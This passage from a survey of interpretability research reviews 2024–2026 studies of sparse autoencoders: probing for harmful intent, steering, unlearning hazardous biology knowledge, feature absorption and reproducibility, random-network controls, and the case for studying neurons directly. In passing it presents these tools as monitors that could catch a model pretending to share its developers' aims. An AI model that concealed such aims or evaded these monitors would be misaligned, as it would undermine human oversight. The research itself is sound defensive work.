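To measure how much a dictionary leaves out, researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and let the later layers continue from there. They then compare the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, with its loss when the activations are all zero:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

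Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% of the loss with the dictionary they studied most closely and 94.5% with their largest. Gao and colleagues recovered 98.2% for GPT-4, but that score is measured against setting the whole residual stream to zero, which ruins a model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. For example, if the normal loss were 2 and the loss with zeros were 12, an SAE that raised the loss to 2.18 would score 98.2%.

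Gao and colleagues therefore proposed a more meaningful measure, the amount of training compute a model would need to reach the same loss. With the SAE's reconstruction in place of one layer's activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The latents that the SAE found may still be accurate, and a monitor could use them to detect the concepts they represent. But the missing part of the activations clearly matters to the model's predictions, so a dangerous concept could be missing from the dictionary but present in the model.

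## The tests of 2025 and DeepMind's decision to deprioritize sparse autoencoders

By the end of 2024, developers judged SAEs mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations, how few latents they used per token, and how well short labels described those latents. Good scores on these measures do not show that an SAE is useful in practice. Several groups therefore compared SAEs with simple methods on downstream tasks, and the simple methods mostly did better. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released Gemma Scope the year before, announced that it was deprioritizing basic SAE research.

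### A different standard

The announcement came with a study by Smith, Rajamanoharan and other members of that team. They doubted that a model has one true list of concepts for an SAE to find, but an imperfect method can still be useful, so they proposed to judge SAEs by their usefulness. If SAEs were eventually going to help with hard problems, such as noticing that a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, they should already help with some easier task that anyone can score. Even if an SAE did not beat a well-built baseline, coming close while working in a different way would have counted in its favour.

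The study also gives a reason to distrust one of the older measures, the average label score, which researchers usually calculate by weighting all latents equally. Suppose 99 latents have clear meanings and are each active on 0.1% of tokens, while one latent with no clear meaning is active on half of all tokens. Then 99% of the latents are clear, but they account for only about 17% of the activations a user would see. Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent by how often it is active.

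### Detecting harmful intent

In their main test, Smith and colleagues tried to detect whether a user's prompt has a harmful purpose, regardless of whether the model refuses it. They expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can use every direction in the activations, including directions that accompany harmful prompts in the training data only by coincidence. A probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn these coincidences.

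The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public test set, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The researchers altered some prompts to disguise a harmful request, and others to make the request innocent while keeping the alarming text. The out-of-distribution set used other collections, including prompts that sound toxic but are not, and kinds of alteration absent from the training set. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. All probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

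The score was the AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher value than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two harmful prompts get 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones get 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four harmful-harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 out of distribution. The best single latent could not fit the training set. Combinations of about 20 latents fitted it and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse out of distribution, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

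The DeepMind researchers suspected that the comparison was unfair, because they had trained the Gemma Scope SAEs on ordinary text and not on the model's own conversations. So they trained new SAEs only on conversations, and separately fine-tuned the existing SAEs on the same kind of data. Both approaches helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed roughly half the gap to the linear probe. Reinitialising some of the latents before fine-tuning made no clear difference, and neither did adding the probe's training prompts to the data.

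The researchers also tested whether the SAE had discarded the relevant information. They trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations, which are built from all the active latents rather than a chosen few. The table shows how much lower this probe scored than one trained on the original activations.

| SAE | Training set | Same distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
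| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss is negligible on familiar prompts. On unfamiliar ones, the original probe ranks about one pair in a thousand in the wrong order, while the probe on the Gemma Scope reconstruction misranks about fifty in a thousand. An SAE can therefore seem almost lossless on familiar prompts and still lose information that a detector needs on unfamiliar ones.

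SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. In an early version of the study, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Some harmless prompts were questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before running the comparison. They note that removing them slightly favoured the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts and generalised worse.

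### A hundred and thirteen datasets

A single task might suit SAEs badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one statement follows from another. They ran their experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs from a different developer. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

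With many SAEs and many tasks, some SAE probe will win somewhere by luck. To account for this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner with a toolkit of five standard methods, including logistic regression (the usual linear probe) and small neural networks. The practitioner picks whichever method does best on validation data and uses it on the test data. The researchers measured how adding SAE probes to the toolkit changed the test score.

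With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little benefit there, so they also made training harder:

- With as few as 2 training examples, and up to 1,024, adding SAE probes did not improve the average.
- When positive examples made up anything from 5% to 95% of the data, it did not help either.
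- When they flipped up to half of the training labels at random, the validation labels were also wrong, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe had no advantage.
- On eight tasks whose test data differed from the training data, they made the same direct comparison, and logistic regression generalised better.

In one failure from the last group, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations, because it was not active on the French phrase at all. Its label mentioned living rooms but did not indicate that the latent covered mainly English.

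In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, preliminary work at Anthropic from 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had earlier found that SAE probes were slightly better at detecting misuse related to biology. Their SAE probe used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried using the highest value on 60 of their tasks, the share of tasks that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

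But the baselines were still reading only the last token. The researchers therefore gave them a probe that also reads the whole prompt:

score = Σₜ αₜ (xₜ·v), with αₜ = softmax over tokens of (xₜ·q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, v is the direction that scores each token, and q controls how much each token counts. Training determines both v and q. Adding this probe to the baselines lowered the SAE win rate to 8.7%. Kantamneni and Engels later wrote that, throughout the project, promising results for SAEs had disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

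The study also compared eight SAE designs from the previous two years. Newer designs rebuild activations better for the same number of active latents, but probes that used them were at most slightly better, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is one of the more worrying results for the field because much of the work on SAEs in those years had gone into improving reconstruction.

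### Steering and concept detection

Probing tests only whether latents help detect a concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, also tested whether they help control a model. They studied two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, and for each layer they took 500 concepts from the public list of labels for Gemma Scope latents. Each concept had 144 training examples, some written by a language model to contain the concept and the rest ordinary responses without it.

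The simplest supervised method in the comparison, difference in means, needs no training beyond taking two averages:

w = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

In the earlier two-number example, the average is (3.5, 2.5) for praise and (2.5, 3.5) for complaints, so w is again the direction (1, −1). Adding a positive multiple of w to the activations steers the model towards praise.

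To score steering, another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, which penalises a method that produces gibberish containing the concept.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
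|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

On detection, most of the SAE's deficit disappeared when the researchers used the training texts to choose the latent. The dictionary usually contained a good detector, but the published label was attached to a different latent. The test took its concepts from the SAEs' own labels, which hurts SAEs when a label is wrong, because every other method learns the labelled concept directly from examples. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the result. The detection test was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

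Choosing better latents did not improve steering with SAEs, which remained far less effective than prompting and fine-tuning. The linear probe was even worse at steering, although it detected concepts better than SAEs in these experiments. A direction that detects a concept well may not be good for steering a model toward it.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

If latents match what a model knows, switching off the right ones should remove a piece of knowledge without harming the rest. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, using two small Gemma models and 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, they counted only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 questions for the older model.

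Farrell and colleagues studied in detail one latent that responded to text about evolution and adaptation. Setting it to zero had no noticeable effect. The model changed its answer to a related question only when they set the latent to a strongly negative value wherever it was active. At about −20, the model chose a wrong answer with more than 99% probability. An SAE never produces negative latent values in normal use, so this intervention is closer to steering the model away from a subject than to deleting its knowledge. They note that the knowledge remains in the weights.

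Farrell and colleagues then compared intervening on sets of 10 to 50 latents with an existing method, which fine-tunes the model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. Both methods could lower the score on the biology questions by similar amounts. The SAE method did more damage to performance on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but less to the model's general ability to predict web text. They concluded that SAEs or the ways of intervening with them would have to improve before the approach could compete with the existing method.

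They also ran a control in which the chosen latents still determined when to intervene, but the program pushed the activation along the direction of a random latent. This worked much worse in the newer model but about as well in the older one. The older model's latents may therefore have served only to detect biology, and any large push may have been enough to disrupt the answer.

### Choosing latents by their effect

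The steering result drew the most direct reply. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that researchers had been choosing the wrong latents. A latent's label normally describes the text that activates it, which may have little to do with what the latent makes the model write. One latent in Gemma 2 was active on the word "primary", but raising it to high strength made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. Another latent made the model write about hair, although words for hair did not typically activate it.

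To find latents of the second sort, Arad and colleagues multiplied a latent's direction by the model's output matrix, which gives the 20 tokens that the direction favours most. They then raised the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and computed

output score = P(after) − P(before), where P = (1 − r/V) × p

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, r is its rank among all tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The hair latent scored 0.81 and the "primary" latent scored 0.000005. High output scores were common only in the last third of the layers, and few latents had both a high output score and a strong tie to their input.

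The researchers reran the steering test on Gemma 2 9B and kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as *AxBench* reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement. That is true relative to the published scores, but their rerun scored higher than those even without the filter, possibly because of different test instructions or an unstable judge. The filter raised their own scores by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. It also discarded the concepts whose latents failed it, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all the concepts. The reply shows that *AxBench* underestimated SAEs, but not that SAEs match fine-tuning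 on the same concepts.

A later reply, Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026), suggests that the problem was the labels instead. They matched latents to the tags users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. When they used the 50 best matches from each site and chose a steering strength separately for every latent, steering scored close to LoRA on several sites. Adding Arad and colleagues' output score helped only modestly. Prompting was still better, and the method needs labelled text, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

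### What DeepMind decided

Smith and colleagues said their team would deprioritise fundamental SAE research "for the moment" and explore other directions, such as studying how two versions of a model differ. They wrote that SAEs in their current form were unlikely to transform interpretability, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. The team would still use SAEs as a tool, especially for exploring puzzling behaviour and faulty datasets. They did not rule out returning to SAE research or advise everyone to stop it. They recommended that those who continued study why SAEs fail at practical tasks instead of making further small gains in reconstruction.

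The DeepMind researchers also wrote that their own probing results would not have been enough to change course. They gave weight to the negative results on probing, steering and unlearning, to known defects such as absorption, and to how few successes there had been, most of them on rather contrived tasks. This evidence is less independent than it appears, because two of the researchers co-wrote *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a third co-wrote the unlearning study, and nearly all the experiments used Gemma models and many of the same SAEs. The repetition on Llama makes it somewhat less likely that the results came from a fault specific to Gemma Scope.

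The researchers offered four possible explanations of why the sparse probes generalised badly:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail.
- It may be such a combination, but the SAE has learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form.
- Some of the relevant concepts may be missing from the dictionary.
- The dictionary may represent misleading clues as well as it represents the real signal, so that a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the real one.

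They guessed that several of these explanations were true at once. Distorted or missing concepts would be training problems that better SAEs might solve, while the first explanation would be a limit of the whole approach. The probes on reconstructions could use every latent and still lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts, which is some evidence that concepts were missing or distorted. The benefit of fine-tuning on conversations also supports this. Neither result shows how much of the gap a better SAE would close.

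### What follows from losing to a probe

A method can lose to a supervised probe and still deserve research, so how much the result counts against SAEs depends largely on whether good ones should have won. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in the discussion of the DeepMind study that even a flawless SAE might have lost. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, and they may not, however well an SAE finds those concepts. He also considered a probe used purely as a classifier to be an ordinary machine-learning method, so its success is evidence that the task didn't need interpretability. He suggested that a fairer test would let people read the labels and decide which latents a classifier may use.

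One of the DeepMind researchers replied that it would have been acceptable for the SAE to come a close second, but that a large gap suggested it had not found the right concepts. If people need to detect harmful intent and a probe finds it where an SAE doesn't, that counts against the SAE as a practical tool, whatever the cause. In the comments on Kantamneni and Engels's post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, someone defending the study similarly thought the results were unimportant to anyone who wants SAEs only for discovering features without supervision, but bad news for anyone who had hoped for wider uses. The commenter also conceded that testing every task at a single layer somewhat favoured the baselines.

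SAE probes do not always do worse than ordinary probes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether probes trained on one dataset to detect if a question is answerable also work on others. Ordinary probes did better within a dataset, but both kinds had mixed results across datasets. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes SAE probes for detecting personal information in text, which transferred from synthetic to real data much better than other probes. Goodfire is an interpretability company with an interest in that result, but Smith and colleagues had looked for this kind of advantage and not found it.

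SAEs have the advantage of needing no labels, but this matters less for known concepts because labels are cheap. In *AxBench*, each training text cost less than $0.00006 to produce, so the 144 examples for a concept cost less than a cent. Someone who can name the concept can usually afford the labels, and then has little reason to accept a worse detector. Needing no labels does help when nobody knows what to look for, as with the question marks in DeepMind's data. Even then, Kantamneni and colleagues found that they could discover similar flaws with an ordinary probe by looking at the texts that activated it most. They added that SAEs made this considerably easier, and that the probe method would probably miss a flaw that was not the most prominent difference between the classes.

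A reader discussing the DeepMind study raised another problem with using human labels as the standard. The model's concept of harmfulness may differ slightly from the one in the datasets. An SAE that found the model's concept would then score worse than a probe trained on the human labels, even though the model's concept would be more useful for understanding its behavior. The reader proposed using SAEs to predict something the model itself does, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. But researchers could also train a linear probe on refusals, and it might well outperform the SAE on that test.

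## Whether sparse autoencoders find the model's own features, 2025 and 2026

An SAE's performance against probes on practical tasks doesn't show whether its latents match the concepts the model computes with, so several groups tested this separately. If they do match, a latent should be active whenever its concept is present, and different dictionaries for the same activations should contain the same latents. An SAE should also do clearly better on a trained network than in a control where there is little to find.

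### Missed words and divided concepts

Absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general one, breaks the first of these expectations. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied it using the first letter of a word, which is easy to check. One latent seemed to represent "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but not on "short", which had its own latent. A linear probe could still recover the first letter of "short" from the model's activations, so the exception came from the SAE rather than the model.

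The latent's top examples would not reveal the gap, since they all start with S. Chanin and colleagues found that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not solve the problem. More training data doesn't reliably help either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often showed less absorption than one trained on 500 million.

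A latent can also miss its concept when only the wording changes. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. The study used TopK SAEs on GPT-2, which keep only the k highest-scoring latents. For rare latents, the rate fell from 64.5% with k = 32 to 49.7% with k = 128, while reconstruction improved. Dictionary size made little difference.

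The cause seems to be that several latents score close to the cutoff. Suppose k is 2 and three latents score 3.00, 1.01 and 1.00. If a paraphrase changes the last two scores to 1.00 and 1.01, the third latent replaces the second, although the activation has hardly changed. With a larger k, more latents have scores this close to the cutoff. Huang and colleagues added a training term that keeps the original latents ranked above their competitors, which raised the rate for rare latents by 8.8 percentage points. Some rare latents may respond to particular words, in which case they should drop out when the words change.

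The second expectation was that different dictionaries would agree. Templeton and colleagues had already seen one latent for San Francisco become eleven in a larger dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested what the additional latents contribute by moving latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information, while others only duplicated what it already had.

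They also trained a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary. It split a latent for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and the entries in large ones can often be split further. A model could use both the specific concept and the general ones, so the split doesn't make the Einstein latent wrong. But it leaves no reason to treat a dictionary of any one size as the model's own list of features, and Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size that suits the task.

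### Different runs, different dictionaries

An SAE's random starting weights affect which latents it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on Llama 3 8B that differed only in these weights. Only about 30% of the 131,000 latents appeared in both of the SAEs being compared. Bricken and colleagues had found the Arabic latent in two separately trained networks, but they had picked it as an easy case, so it was a poor guide to whether other latents would recur.

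Two dictionaries with different latents may still span the same subspace of the activations. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a plane, and so do (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), although no direction in one pair matches a direction in the other. Ghosh and colleagues cite two studies that support this. In one, the spaces that latents span were similar even across different language models. In the other, the latents that varied between runs contributed little to reconstruction and clustered in small subspaces that recurred across runs. This is reassuring for anyone who needs the subspace as a whole, but it doesn't help with labeling, monitoring or switching off a single latent, which is what researchers normally use SAEs for.

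Ghosh and colleagues tested whether more data makes individual latents reproducible. They trained SAEs on different amounts of data for the same number of steps, then paired each SAE's latents one to one with those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of strict matches rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. At 50 million tokens, reconstruction was already very close to the reference's, so an SAE can do almost as well on the usual scores even when more than two thirds of its latents have no close counterpart in the reference.

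They also proved that the dictionaries converge given enough data, but the proof assumes that the training objective has a single best dictionary, apart from the order of its entries. More data reduces sampling noise but gives no basis for choosing between two dictionaries that fit the activations equally well, so the rise to 29% doesn't show that the figure would eventually approach 100%.

### Latents in networks with random weights

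In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the idea behind the 2018 randomization tests to SAEs. They trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and had a language model label the latents. The average label scores were similar to those for trained transformers. Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control but had not scored its latents.

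One possible reason is that text already consists of many separate items, each rare. An untrained transformer gives every occurrence of "dog" the same starting vector, and its random layers may preserve enough of that vector for an SAE to learn a "dog" latent. The label "dog" would then predict the latent's activity very well, even though the network has learned nothing about dogs. Random networks may also create some of this sparse structure themselves.

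Heap and colleagues found latents in trained models that clearly came from learned computation. They object to averaging scores over all latents, because the average doesn't separate these latents from ones that only reflect the input. A good average label score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found what a model learned.

### Known features and frozen dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so its settings matched the true values. They counted a true direction as recovered if a latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

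In the more realistic version, some features occurred in about one activation in 16 and others in one in 300,000. The reconstructions from all four SAE designs captured about 71% of the variance in the activations. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK (which lets the number of active latents vary from token to token) recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. The most common 8% of features account for more than half of all occurrences in this set-up, which helps explain how an SAE can miss most features and still reconstruct the activations well.

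Feature frequency cannot explain BatchTopK's poor recovery in the simpler version, where all features were equally common. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, but it found a different dictionary that worked fairly well and explained about 67% of the variance. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, possibly because its strict limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative dictionaries.

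For real language models nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns when each latent is active.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
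- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder's directions stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

They concluded that these baselines match fully trained SAEs on the standard measures. However, no single baseline did so on every measure, and the figures in the paper's summary come from different ones. The explained variance of 0.79 (against 0.85 for the trained SAE) and the score of 0.73 on editing facts (against 0.72) come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which also scored 0.88 on automated labelling in the main text (against 0.90). The probing score of 0.69 (against 0.72) comes from a Frozen Decoder whose random directions follow the spread of real activations. That decoder had an explained variance of only 0.57 and scored 0.55 on editing.

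### How random a cosine of 0.8 is

The Soft-Frozen Decoder produced the most striking results, and it is less random than its name suggests. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and t the direction of a real concept, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Training can move the latent to

d = 0.8r + 0.6t

This direction also has length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine with r is 0.8, so it satisfies the restriction, and its cosine with t has risen from 0 to 0.6. It is realistic to assume that r and t are at right angles, because two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

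Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any latent can point exactly at a given concept. The calculation is correct, but it doesn't rule out a partial match. Their scores for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, given in the table, show how much the latents' remaining freedom to move matters. The table also gives the highest cosine that each restriction allows between a latent and a concept at right angles to the latent's starting direction.

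| Minimum cosine with the random start | Highest cosine with the concept | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1.00 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (completely frozen) | 0.00 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Letting the directions turn by 18 degrees (a cosine of 0.95) raises explained variance from 0.430 to 0.691 and the editing score from 0.562 to 0.681. Many latents are active at once, so small useful changes in their directions can add up. The Soft-Frozen Decoder's success is therefore not evidence that random directions are enough.

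Another problem with the label scores is that they depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. In both decoder baselines the encoder trains freely, so it can learn to detect a real pattern in the text regardless of the decoder. The Frozen Encoder is a fairer control for labels. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5.

The criticism is strongest for probing. Completely random directions scored 0.669 on that test, more than the partly trained ones, and with 73,728 latents to choose from, some will fit a concept by luck. The editing test is uninformative for a different reason. Its score averages whether an edit changes the intended fact (moving Paris to Japan, for instance) and whether it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At the other two sites tested, in Gemma and Llama, every dictionary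 scored between 0.48 and 0.53, whether trained or frozen.

Across all three sites, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, and in all 30 comparisons on explained variance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and the evidence supports that narrower conclusion. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new SAE design and reporting the gap on each measure.

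### Dead salmon and questions without a unique answer

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025), Méloux and colleagues, who had counted 85 circuits for XOR, described these results as part of a wider pattern. The scan of the dead fish went wrong because the analysis did not adequately guard against chance findings. Similarly, attribution, probing, SAEs and even causal analysis can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. For example, the sentiment probes did no better on BERT than on its randomised copies.

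The paper connects false discoveries, poor generalization and high variance to a fourth problem, that many interpretability questions have no unique answer. SAEs have had all four problems. Heap and colleagues' well-labelled latents in random networks are false discoveries if someone reads them as learned concepts. The "living room" latent generalized poorly because it failed on French text, and the dictionaries that changed with the starting numbers show high variance. On artificial activations, BatchTopK found a workable dictionary with almost none of the true features, which illustrates the lack of a unique answer.

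An answer can fail to be unique for two reasons. A question is underspecified when the evidence so far fits several explanations but further evidence could decide between them. Two rotated dictionaries for the same plane may be an example, because an experiment could test which directions the later layers respond to. An outcome is overdetermined when the network contains more than one sufficient cause, like nodes A and B in the paper's small network. The right explanation then has to include all of them, and further testing won't reveal a single true cause.

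Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives. For an SAE, this would mean reporting how often a latent reappears in other training runs and how it compares with latents from a suitable control.

### The case for going back to neurons

All this work assumed that single neurons are too confusing to study directly. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, rejected that assumption in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He had helped develop the study of individual neurons while at OpenAI, and he now argues that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence for superposition.

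Part of Cammarata's evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers first studied the problem. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. In another famous circuit, which Cammarata found with Chris Olah in 2019, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of that kind.

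He then trained new versions of the network with improved architectures but the same size and training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none in the original to 99 to 100% in the new versions. He also varied the size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the small networks covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, which split into particular kinds of car in larger networks. Superposition predicts instead that smaller networks will pack more unrelated concepts together. This is a better test than rereading old examples, because the two accounts predict different results.

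Cammarata gives preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He counts each neuron as two "poles", one for positive and one for negative activation. Roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. By comparison, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model scored 0 for interpretability.

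The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job for a neuron. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this spread to neighbouring patterns "recursive generalization" and counts the patterns as related. A stricter judge could count two or three jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage also depends on how many weak activations are included. He calls it a "broad pointer" and the essay a working hypothesis.

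Reactions were mixed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

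Goodfire published more systematic evidence in November, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of those MLPs' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others, though the researchers accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

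They also tested written descriptions of the neurons. A language model given a description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because an overly broad description can still pass. In a harder test, they simulated a neuron's strong activations from its description and put the simulated values into the model. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues also compared neurons with random directions, an important control because random directions in BERT had looked as meaningful as neurons.

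The sparsity result came from one model, so inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. With the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss, the share of neurons a model needed for each token fell with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear function, an explanation of a single token that lists 286,000 of them is too long for anyone to read. For the Qwen model that Goodfire tested, the share rose from 7.8% to about 18% when inneratom-ai included the neurons that process every token.

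Some of the confusion about neurons may come from describing only what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but for both, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Arad and colleagues had found a similar difference between what activates an SAE latent and what it makes the model write.

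A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), gave neurons the kind of practical test that SAEs had failed. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Finding neurons that are easy to interpret would not settle whether superposition exists. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to several concepts without superposition. For example, if two neurons represent two concepts with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both concepts, yet there are no more concepts than dimensions. Superposition could also occur in one part of a transformer and not in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition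 in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the MLP neurons.

This limits how far Goodfire's findings count against SAEs. The findings directly challenge the reason for Bricken and colleagues' first SAEs, which replaced MLP neurons as the units of analysis. But many later SAEs, including Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries for Claude, decompose the residual stream, which has no neurons to analyze instead.

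## Gradients, relevance and attention in later circuit analysis, 2021 to 2026

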